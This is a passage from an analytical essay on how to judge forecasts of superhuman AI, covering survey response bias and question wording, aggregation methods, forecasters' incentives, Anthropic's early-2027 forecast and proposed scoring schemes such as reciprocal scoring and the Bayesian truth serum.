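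The same is true of longer chains. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an Automated Coder arrives within five years, a 70% chance that, if it does, a Superhuman AI Researcher follows within the same five years, and a 50% chance that this leads to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance of all three. If the first two steps arrive roughly when she expected, she has earned some trust. But the final 50% still depends on an untested argument, and if the right number were 10%, her original forecast should have been under 6%.

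A chain of forecasts spread over several years also gives forecasters some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, because they can learn that they were wrong about an early step and adjust the later ones. The steps need to be fairly close together, because a forecast of what follows an event can't be scored if the event never happens.

Choosing the steps is harder than scoring them. Nuclear specialists knew what a country needs to build a bomb, but nobody has a complete list of what AI needs to surpass people at everything, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected mathematics to come last. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a sensible way to look for missing steps. Its organisers asked experts to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next survey, according to the discussion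 in *Introducing LEAP*. Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

The AI Futures Project already forecasts in steps. If its Superhuman AI Researcher arrives on schedule, in 2027, the project's members will deserve more trust about how quickly AI research can be automated. But that wouldn't answer Tadepalli's objection about the need for data from other fields. To answer it, they would have to name a field where data is slow to collect, predict how fast automated researchers will make progress in it, and say now how much they would change their forecast if progress was slow.

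## Who is asked, who answers, and how much does the wording matter?

A survey of AI forecasts can mislead readers because of who answers it or how the organisers word it. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the biases in who replies seem fairly small, at least where anyone has been able to measure them. Wording has much larger effects. In 2023, two ways of asking nearly the same question produced median dates 69 years apart.

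### Four filters

Opinions about AI pass through four filters before reaching a reader. People decide whether to enter the field, organisers decide whom to invite, invitees decide whether to reply, and other writers decide which results to quote.

A survey can overstate how many researchers expect superhuman AI soon if those researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers expect it within ten years. The subject interests them, so 25% of them reply, while only 10% of the other 700 do. The organisers receive 75 replies from the first group and 70 from the second, so 52% of respondents expect superhuman AI within ten years, compared with 30% of all 1,000 researchers.

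The overall response rate in this example is 14.5%. The organisers would have seen the same rate if everyone had been equally likely to reply, so they can't detect the bias from the rate alone. Inviting 100,000 researchers instead of 1,000 wouldn't remove the bias, because the result would still be 52% and would only look more precise.

### Who replied to AI Impacts

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to write to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that they had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. They also sent several reminders. The survey took about 16 minutes, and they paid respondents $50 because payment had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot.

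In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace defends the response rate as normal for a survey of this size, and notes that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. But as the example shows, a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Her stronger evidence is that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If the questions had put sceptics off, more people should have left partway through.

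Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. These lower response rates matter only if the people who didn't reply have different opinions, and citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

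People in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The survey's average forecast is therefore probably a little too late, but correcting for this would move it by less than a year even if half of all AI researchers were in Asia.

Even if the survey attracted people who are preoccupied with superhuman AI, they can't have moved its median far. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If all of them gave earlier dates than everyone else, removing them would shift the median to the answer that is now at about the 54th percentile.

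However, the difference in reply rates in the example could arise if some people found the survey only slightly more worthwhile than their colleagues did, even if they weren't preoccupied with AI. Nobody has measured whether this happens. In one version of the HLMI question, about 15% of respondents gave at least an even chance of HLMI within ten years. If people with that view were 2.5 times as likely to reply as others, as in the example, their true share would be about 7%. If they were 2.5 times less likely to reply, perhaps because they were busy building AI, it would be about 31%.

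Grace asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons. Only 12 answered. Two of them objected to the effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as helping people who want to slow AI down.

### How LEAP recruits

LEAP's organisers look for people policymakers would likely consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, people who had worked on leading AI models, and staff of policy institutes. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which led to another 172 invitations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reports that 7% of the people on the main lists (280 of 4,013) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

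People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. They were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, almost exactly the ratio in the example. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

The organisers corrected for this by giving less weight to the first group and more to the second, so that each counted roughly in proportion to its share of the invitees. The results hardly changed, which suggests that neither group's forecasts were very unusual. But weights can correct only for characteristics that the organisers recorded. If economists who expect fast progress are more likely to reply than other economists of the same age, sex and affiliation, weighting won't remove the resulting bias.

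LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff made similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and superforecasters differed much less between groups than within them. Inviting more economists and fewer engineers would probably not have changed LEAP's medians much.

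This is surprising because people often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and that company employees are enthusiastic. But LEAP had only 68 to 119 experts in each group, and they disagreed widely, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides little evidence about whether people at the most advanced companies expect faster progress.

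### Do people choose a field because of their forecast?

The groups may also be similar because nearly all of their members chose to work on AI. Someone who believes at 20 that superhuman AI will arrive within a decade has a good reason to go into AI safety. If she still says "within a decade" at 30, her forecast may reflect what she believed before she became an expert, and little of what she has learned since.

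Sceptics also self-select. An economist who thinks AI is a minor technology will study something else, so organisers who look for economists publishing on AI won't find her. A linguist who thinks language models are a dead end is unlikely to submit papers to AI conferences. If we discount AI safety researchers because they held their views before they joined the field, we should also discount critics who stayed out because of their own views.

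The strength of this effect is hard to judge from a single survey. AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject should improve people's predictions, but that worried people may also think about it more.

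Changes in forecasts are more informative than the forecasts themselves, because career choices can explain why people hold a view but not why they revise it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of LEAP's experts and superforecasters to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, differences in who was invited can't explain the increases. The increases were small, though, and 11% of participants lowered their forecasts by more than a full level.

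The 13-year shift in the date for HLMI between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys also seems to be a real change of opinion. AI Impacts had added four venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample. (It isn't thousands of independent pieces of evidence, though, since many researchers were reacting to the same news.)

### Tasks and occupations

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers about HLMI, which it defines by *tasks*, and another group about full automation of labour, which it defines by *occupations*. The median dates for the two were 69 years apart.

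These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, not decades after it. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the time companies would take to adopt the machines isn't a sufficient explanation.

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap in years |
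|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap appeared in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or they may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had respondents name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation.

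If that last explanation is right, the later date might be the more considered one. But the difference could also mean that most respondents had no settled opinion about either date and made one up when asked.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also randomly split its respondents, giving half a probability and asking for a year, and giving the other half a year and asking for a probability. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve of probability over time either way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers for HLMI.

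| What AI Impacts asked | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The first group gave a 50% chance at 20 years, while the second group gave only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined them, the two versions gave 17 and 34 years. The published date of 2047 mixes the two.

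Nobody knows which version is more accurate. The 10, 20 and 40 years that AI Impacts mentioned may have served as hints, since respondents might assume that these are the sensible timeframes to consider.

Forecasts for the next few years matter most for claims that superhuman AI is near. The first group gave a 10% chance within five years and the second gave the same chance within ten, so the wording alone can double the time researchers expect before the chance reaches 10%.

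Wording can have even larger effects on estimates of very small probabilities. In an experiment that Bouchard and Grace both discuss, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that this effect can't explain most of the researchers' answers, many of which were well above 5%.

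Such effects make the exact dates unreliable, but the surveys are still useful. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same, so the wording can't explain why forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the version of the question that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

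Each respondent gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To get a single date, analysts draw a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski tested how much the date depends on the method.

How analysts draw the curves turned out to matter little. AI Impacts had used gamma distributions, a family of curves that usually can't pass through three points because they have only two adjustable parameters. Some of the curves fit individual answers very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that passed through every point, the combined result barely changed.

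The method of combining the experts' forecasts mattered much more. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 5%, 40% and 90% that HLMI will arrive by a certain year. Their mean is 27% and their median is 5%. Most of the mean comes from the two highest answers, but the median would still be 5% if both had been 6%. AI Impacts uses the mean. For early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, so the mean is higher than the median and makes HLMI look closer.

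Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He also combines the answers about tasks and occupations because he regards them as two versions of one question.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI Impacts' method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

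(The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's comparison and differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The same survey can therefore support a one-in-five chance by 2031 or by 2048. Adamczewski's 2073 isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the other dates. If people gave two incompatible answers because they misunderstood one of the questions, finding out which question would be better than averaging the answers. But merging the answers does prevent readers from choosing whichever date they like.

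Writers do seem to favor the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, 2116, for occupations. Seven articles are a small sample, but someone who learned about the survey from one of them would probably see only the earlier date.

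Organisers can also change what a result appears to mean when they summarise their own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI referred to the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in its summary refers to "the top human performance". A reader who relied on the footnote would mistake the panel's date of 2050 for a forecast of something much closer to superhuman AI.

### LEAP's three scenarios

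In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents which would best match reality. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and reduces years of research to days or months.

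In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the panel's slow scenario involves a lot of progress. Respondents had no way to say that AI would improve less than that, and seeing such a scenario labelled "slow" might have made them expect more progress.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. He added that other questions allow much lower forecasts, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute, argued that if the wording had strongly affected the answers, they should have conflicted with the answers to those other questions.

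Bouchard is right that the only good way to measure the label's effect is to give different people different versions, as AI Impacts did. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the label influenced the answers. But Bouchard's description of the slow scenario as AGI or nearly AGI is now outdated, at least for programming. Within months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tests, longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs, although METR's tasks differ from freelance jobs.

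Bouchard also found a more basic mistake. LEAP asked what *percentage of panelists* would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% will choose it if it doesn't. She should expect an average share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, which is more than twice the 10% chance she gives rapid progress.

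Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected its report and now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show which question the respondents thought they were answering.

In the later study of economic effects, Karger and colleagues used the same three scenarios but asked people directly for their own probabilities. Economists gave an average probability of 61% to moderate or rapid progress. The comparable LEAP figure, from a different group of experts, was 72%. Asking directly avoids confusing shares with probabilities, but Bouchard's first objection still applies because the lowest option was still the slow scenario.

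### What a median conceals

Suppose two panels of experts both give a median date of 2050 for AGI. On the first, every expert says 2050 but is very unsure. On the second, half the experts are nearly certain of 2030 and the other half are nearly certain of 2070. Nobody on the first panel knows when AGI will arrive. Half of the second panel is badly wrong, and it would be very useful to know which half.

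LEAP's panel is a mixture of the two. Murphy and colleagues measured the total spread of its forecasts as a variance, which they divided into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between experts' central estimates.

Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the total spread in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more, and a typical expert's own range was almost as wide, from 9% to 28%.

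Settling the disagreement would still leave much of the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the forecasts for work hours was 22 percentage points. If everyone agreed on a central estimate but remained as unsure as before, it would still be about 16 points.

The published dates for AGI also leave out disagreement among experts. LEAP's 25% chance by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065 (assuming AGI arrives before 2100) are medians of individual experts' answers, so they describe a typical expert's own uncertainty. If disagreement adds as much variance here as it does on other questions, the range for the whole panel should be about √2 (1.4) times as wide. That would move the 25% point from 2039 to roughly 2034.

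The wider range gives a truer picture of what the experts believe, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast. Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a badly calibrated one. Adamczewski's summary of the AI Impacts survey also gives a truer picture of experts' beliefs, showing that a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

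## What do forecasters gain or lose by what they say?

People who forecast superhuman AI have little to gain from being right, because nobody can score them until it arrives or a distant deadline passes. They have more to gain or lose from how investors, employers, donors and readers react today. These incentives can make forecasts earlier or later, and bolder or more cautious. Readers who know the direction of the bias can partly correct for it.

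### How a scoring rule can make honesty pay

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. Her Brier score will be (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. The score she should expect is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

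The formula also shows that a small exaggeration barely worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes 10% and says 20%, her expected score worsens by 0.01. Suppose journalists quote her more often when she gives a higher probability, and she values the extra quotes at b per unit of probability, on the same scale as her score. She will then choose the q that maximises bq − (q − p)², which is q = p + b/2. If b is 0.2, she will report a probability ten percentage points higher than the one she believes.

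Contests that pay only the winner distort forecasts much more. If 20 forecasters all believe an event has a 30% chance and all say so, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. But if one of them says 29%, that forecaster has a 70% chance of winning outright, because the lowest forecast wins if the event doesn't happen. The others then have a reason to go even lower, while a few do better by giving high forecasts, which win if the event happens.

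Once 14 forecasters say 0% and six say 100%, none of them gains by changing their forecast. Each of the 14 has a 70% chance of splitting the prize 14 ways, and each of the six has a 30% chance of splitting it six ways, so everyone's expected share is again 5% of the prize. The average forecast is still 30%, but a reader would see extreme disagreement among forecasters who all believe the probability is 30%.

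Delay weakens the incentive to report honestly, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose an organiser promises $1,000 minus a penalty of $1,000 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 10% but says 30% expects to lose $40 by misreporting. If the question resolves in 24 years and she could earn 5% a year on her money, that loss is worth about $12 today. If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, a forecaster who says 0% never faces a penalty, because if she is wrong, nobody will be alive to collect it.

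### What reputation does to economic forecasters

Economists have studied these pressures in their own profession, where forecasts can be checked every year. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled employers who pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being the most accurate. In the model, as in the contest above, forecasters with identical information deliberately make different forecasts. In 20 years of published forecasts of US economic growth, the forecasters whose employers had most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, which fits the model.

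Concern for reputation can also move forecasts towards the consensus. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a forecaster who wants clients to think she is well informed. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, and her own data point to 4%. She gives the two equal weight and believes 3%. If she says 3%, her clients can work out that her data pointed to 4%, and if growth turns out to be 3%, as she expects, they will think less of her data. She would rather say 2.5%, so that they infer her data pointed to 3%.

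Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that her forecasts then become vague instead of biased. In a contest where only the winner gains, they find the opposite distortion, with forecasts too far apart.

Whether forecasters make bold predictions or stay close to the consensus seems to depend on what they would lose by being wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

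If AI forecasters are similar, a well-known commentator is freer to name a startling date than a junior researcher is. The junior researcher will probably stay close to her colleagues' consensus, which may be 2029 at an AI safety group and 2060 in a university department. Herding in both places would produce two tight clusters of forecasts, which an outsider could easily mistake for two independent bodies of evidence.

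### Who benefits from which forecast

Company leaders can use short timelines to attract money and staff. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the filing's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An investor who thinks such self-improvement is decades away has little reason to pay a high price for the shares.

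A leader's forecast may also be partly a plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given March 2028 as the company's date for automated AI research, but described it as an internal goal that might be quite wrong. Managers often set ambitious goals to make people work faster, so a goal is weaker evidence than a forecast with the same date.

When the leader of an AI company warns of danger, his interests are harder to work out. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was then ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everyone might protect its lead, and a warning that a product is dangerously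 powerful also advertises its power. But the same warning makes regulation more likely and may frighten customers.

Safety organisations get more attention and donations if people think superhuman AI is close, but they lose credibility if they raise the alarm too early. Academics and critics can earn a reputation for sobriety by doubting the companies, and a critic who has spent years calling AI overhyped would be embarrassed to say it is nearly superhuman. Doubt is also safer for their reputations until superhuman AI arrives.

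Employees of AI companies often hold shares, so they have much the same financial interest as their leaders. They also see results that outsiders don't. Their testimony is therefore most useful when it differs from the company's position, because owning shares can't explain the difference.

### Why a motive weakens evidence without reversing it

A financial motive to say "soon" normally makes a forecaster more likely to say it whether superhuman AI is near or far off. This brings the forecast's likelihood ratio closer to 1, which makes it weaker evidence. People sometimes treat the motive as a reason to believe the opposite of the forecast, but that would be right only if the forecaster were more likely to say "soon" when superhuman AI is far off than when it is near.

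Take again the honest expert who says "soon" with probability 0.6 if superhuman AI is near and 0.3 if it isn't. An executive has the same knowledge, but there is a probability m that his interests lead him to say "soon" whatever he believes. Otherwise he answers honestly. His "soon" then has a likelihood ratio of

(m + 0.6(1 − m)) / (m + 0.3(1 − m)).

| Chance that interest decides his answer (m) | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | A 10% belief becomes | Likelihood ratio of "not soon" | A 10% belief becomes |
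|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 18% | 0.57 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 12% | 0.57 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 10.3% | 0.57 | 6% |

As m approaches 1, his saying "soon" provides almost no evidence that superhuman AI is near, but it never becomes evidence that superhuman AI is far away. His saying "not soon" is equally strong evidence whatever the strength of the motive, because he says it only when he is answering honestly. The ratio is 0.4(1 − m) / 0.7(1 − m), and the factor (1 − m) cancels. This is why courts, historians and ordinary listeners trust statements against interest.

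Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, which suggests that m isn't close to 1 for them.

Mowshowitz complains that so many people shortened their timelines only after METR's report on Anthropic, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. By the same reasoning, it is reasonable to shorten them more in response to METR, because METR has no shares to sell. But people who had given the companies' statements no weight were making a mistake, and should have shortened their timelines a little earlier.

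It can be hard to tell whether forecasters are speaking against their own interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have told investors anything so alarming. But shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as routine. If so, the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

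Actions are more convincing when they require a sacrifice. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it had begun working with outside evaluators placed inside the company. A company that didn't believe in the danger would have less reason to give up revenue, though this account of the sacrifice comes from Amodei himself.

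Jacob Coxon's case is clearer. He spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned on September 8 and left the industry, according to the website The State of AI. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence, and gave up a well-paid career to say so a few weeks before his employer filed to sell shares. Public resignations, which the site calls a recognised genre, bring some reward, but it is hard to believe that the attention was worth more than the job.

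*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that both men warned that something frightening could happen within months. Their interests differ, so a shared motive can't explain their agreement. But they worked at the same company and saw some of the same results, so their warnings aren't independent.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In its March 2025 recommendations for US policy on AI, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

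Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in autumn 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control. He found that the forecast's strength varied between documents. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the recommendations it sent to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI *could* emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The phrase "we expect" appeared only on Anthropic's web page about the recommendations.

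These differences matter for incentives. Someone who says "could" gets credit for foresight if the event happens and can't be wrong if it doesn't. To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt read it as a probability of about 50%, and specified what powerful AI would have to be capable of:

- doing AI research and development with practically no human help
- doing nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields
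- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI clearly couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed.

He put its chance of coming true at 6%. A safety organisation might be expected to favour short timelines, so his low estimate is, at least in part, a statement against interest. He also knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines as short as those of Amodei and a co-founder, Jack Clark, though many people's timelines there were only somewhat longer. Other employees presumably saw much of the same private evidence, so that evidence alone can't explain the leaders' earlier date.

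Success would count more in favour of the 50% forecast than failure would count against it. If powerful AI arrived by July 2027, that would favour the 50% forecast over Greenblatt's 6% by 0.5/0.06, or about 8 to 1. If it didn't, that would favour Greenblatt's forecast by only 0.94/0.5, or about 1.9 to 1. Greenblatt said that one failure shouldn't count too heavily against a forecast of 50%.

He therefore worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. He started from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which powerful AI arrives around September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that reality was about four months behind the scenario. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, about 27 months of the scenario would have to happen in 17, so he shortened the remaining timeline to roughly 60% of its length.

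| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers at the company 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research and development |

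Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower, with a speed-up of about 1.75 by the end of 2026. He also said in advance that he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15% if the June milestones were met. Such commitments help readers a great deal, but few forecasters of superhuman AI make them.

Progress in early 2026 fell between the two predictions. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 by spring, a little short of the March milestone but close to what Greenblatt had expected for December. Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a larger effect, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a forum discussion started by wunan. One participant didn't believe these figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when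 they used AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster, so people can exaggerate without any motive to deceive.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that spring that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check, but the figure seemed to be about 20 times. He still expected at least two more years of human involvement in AI research, and he gave no new figure for early 2027.

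METR's November report makes Anthropic's forecast look less far-fetched. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, progress is 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By that estimate, Anthropic has already passed the September milestone.

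The conversion may well be wrong, since AI may now be helping researchers choose experiments as well as write code, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. Tadepalli suspects that more computing power for experiments explains a good part of the acceleration.

Anthropic's date still looks too early. Lifland and colleagues, whose timelines are among the shortest, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and powerful AI as Greenblatt defines it is harder to achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's findings consistent with the companies' statements, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance of one arriving before July is less than 25%, and powerful AI by then must be even less likely. So 50%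 now seems too high, and 6% is probably too low.

Amodei's own wording has also changed. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trends behind AI progress continue for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This is later than the date Anthropic gave in 2025, and it is conditional.

### Paying forecasters when nobody will know the answer

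*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward honest forecasts on questions that won't resolve in time to pay anyone. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each forecaster for how closely they predict the other group's median. Forecasters can't talk to the other group, so their best strategy may be to estimate the true probability and assume the other group will do the same. In an experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

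Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match another group's forecast score just as well for agreeing on a false number as on a true one. Suppose a researcher has seen unpublished results that convince her the chance of superhuman AI within five years is 20%, but she expects the other group to say 5%. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the two forecasts, she expects to lose 0.0225 by saying 20% and nothing by saying 5%. She therefore has a reason to leave out what only she knows, which is what readers most need from an expert.

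In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants predicted one another's forecasts, and the organisers paid bonuses to those who did this well and also wrote persuasive reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who predicted others' views more accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events, this is evidence for the lower estimates. But it has a simpler explanation. Most participants gave fairly low estimates. The median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median domain expert put it at 6%. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical opinion will predict typical opinions well without any special insight. Someone who puts the risk at 40% will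 predict them badly, even if 40% is right. The institute is still testing whether the measure is an early sign of long-range accuracy.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

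score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. People also earn something for accurate predictions.

Suppose people are asked whether superhuman AI will arrive within five years. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 points, and everyone who said no loses 0.13 points, even though 70% said no.

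Forecasters benefit from honesty because people treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who believes superhuman AI is near will usually expect "yes" to be a more common answer than other people realise. Prelec proved that if enough people take part, start from the same background beliefs and expect the others to be honest, nobody can expect to gain by lying.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) later used surprisingly common answers to look for the truth itself. Many Americans think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it is Harrisburg expect few others to know. The correct answer is therefore more common than predicted, so the method selects it even when most people are mistaken.

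That works because some people know the capital and also know why others are mistaken. Nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, so the serum can't reveal the date. "Yes" could be surprisingly common merely because believers had kept quiet about their views. The serum may still be a good way to get honest opinions from people whose employers would prefer a different answer.

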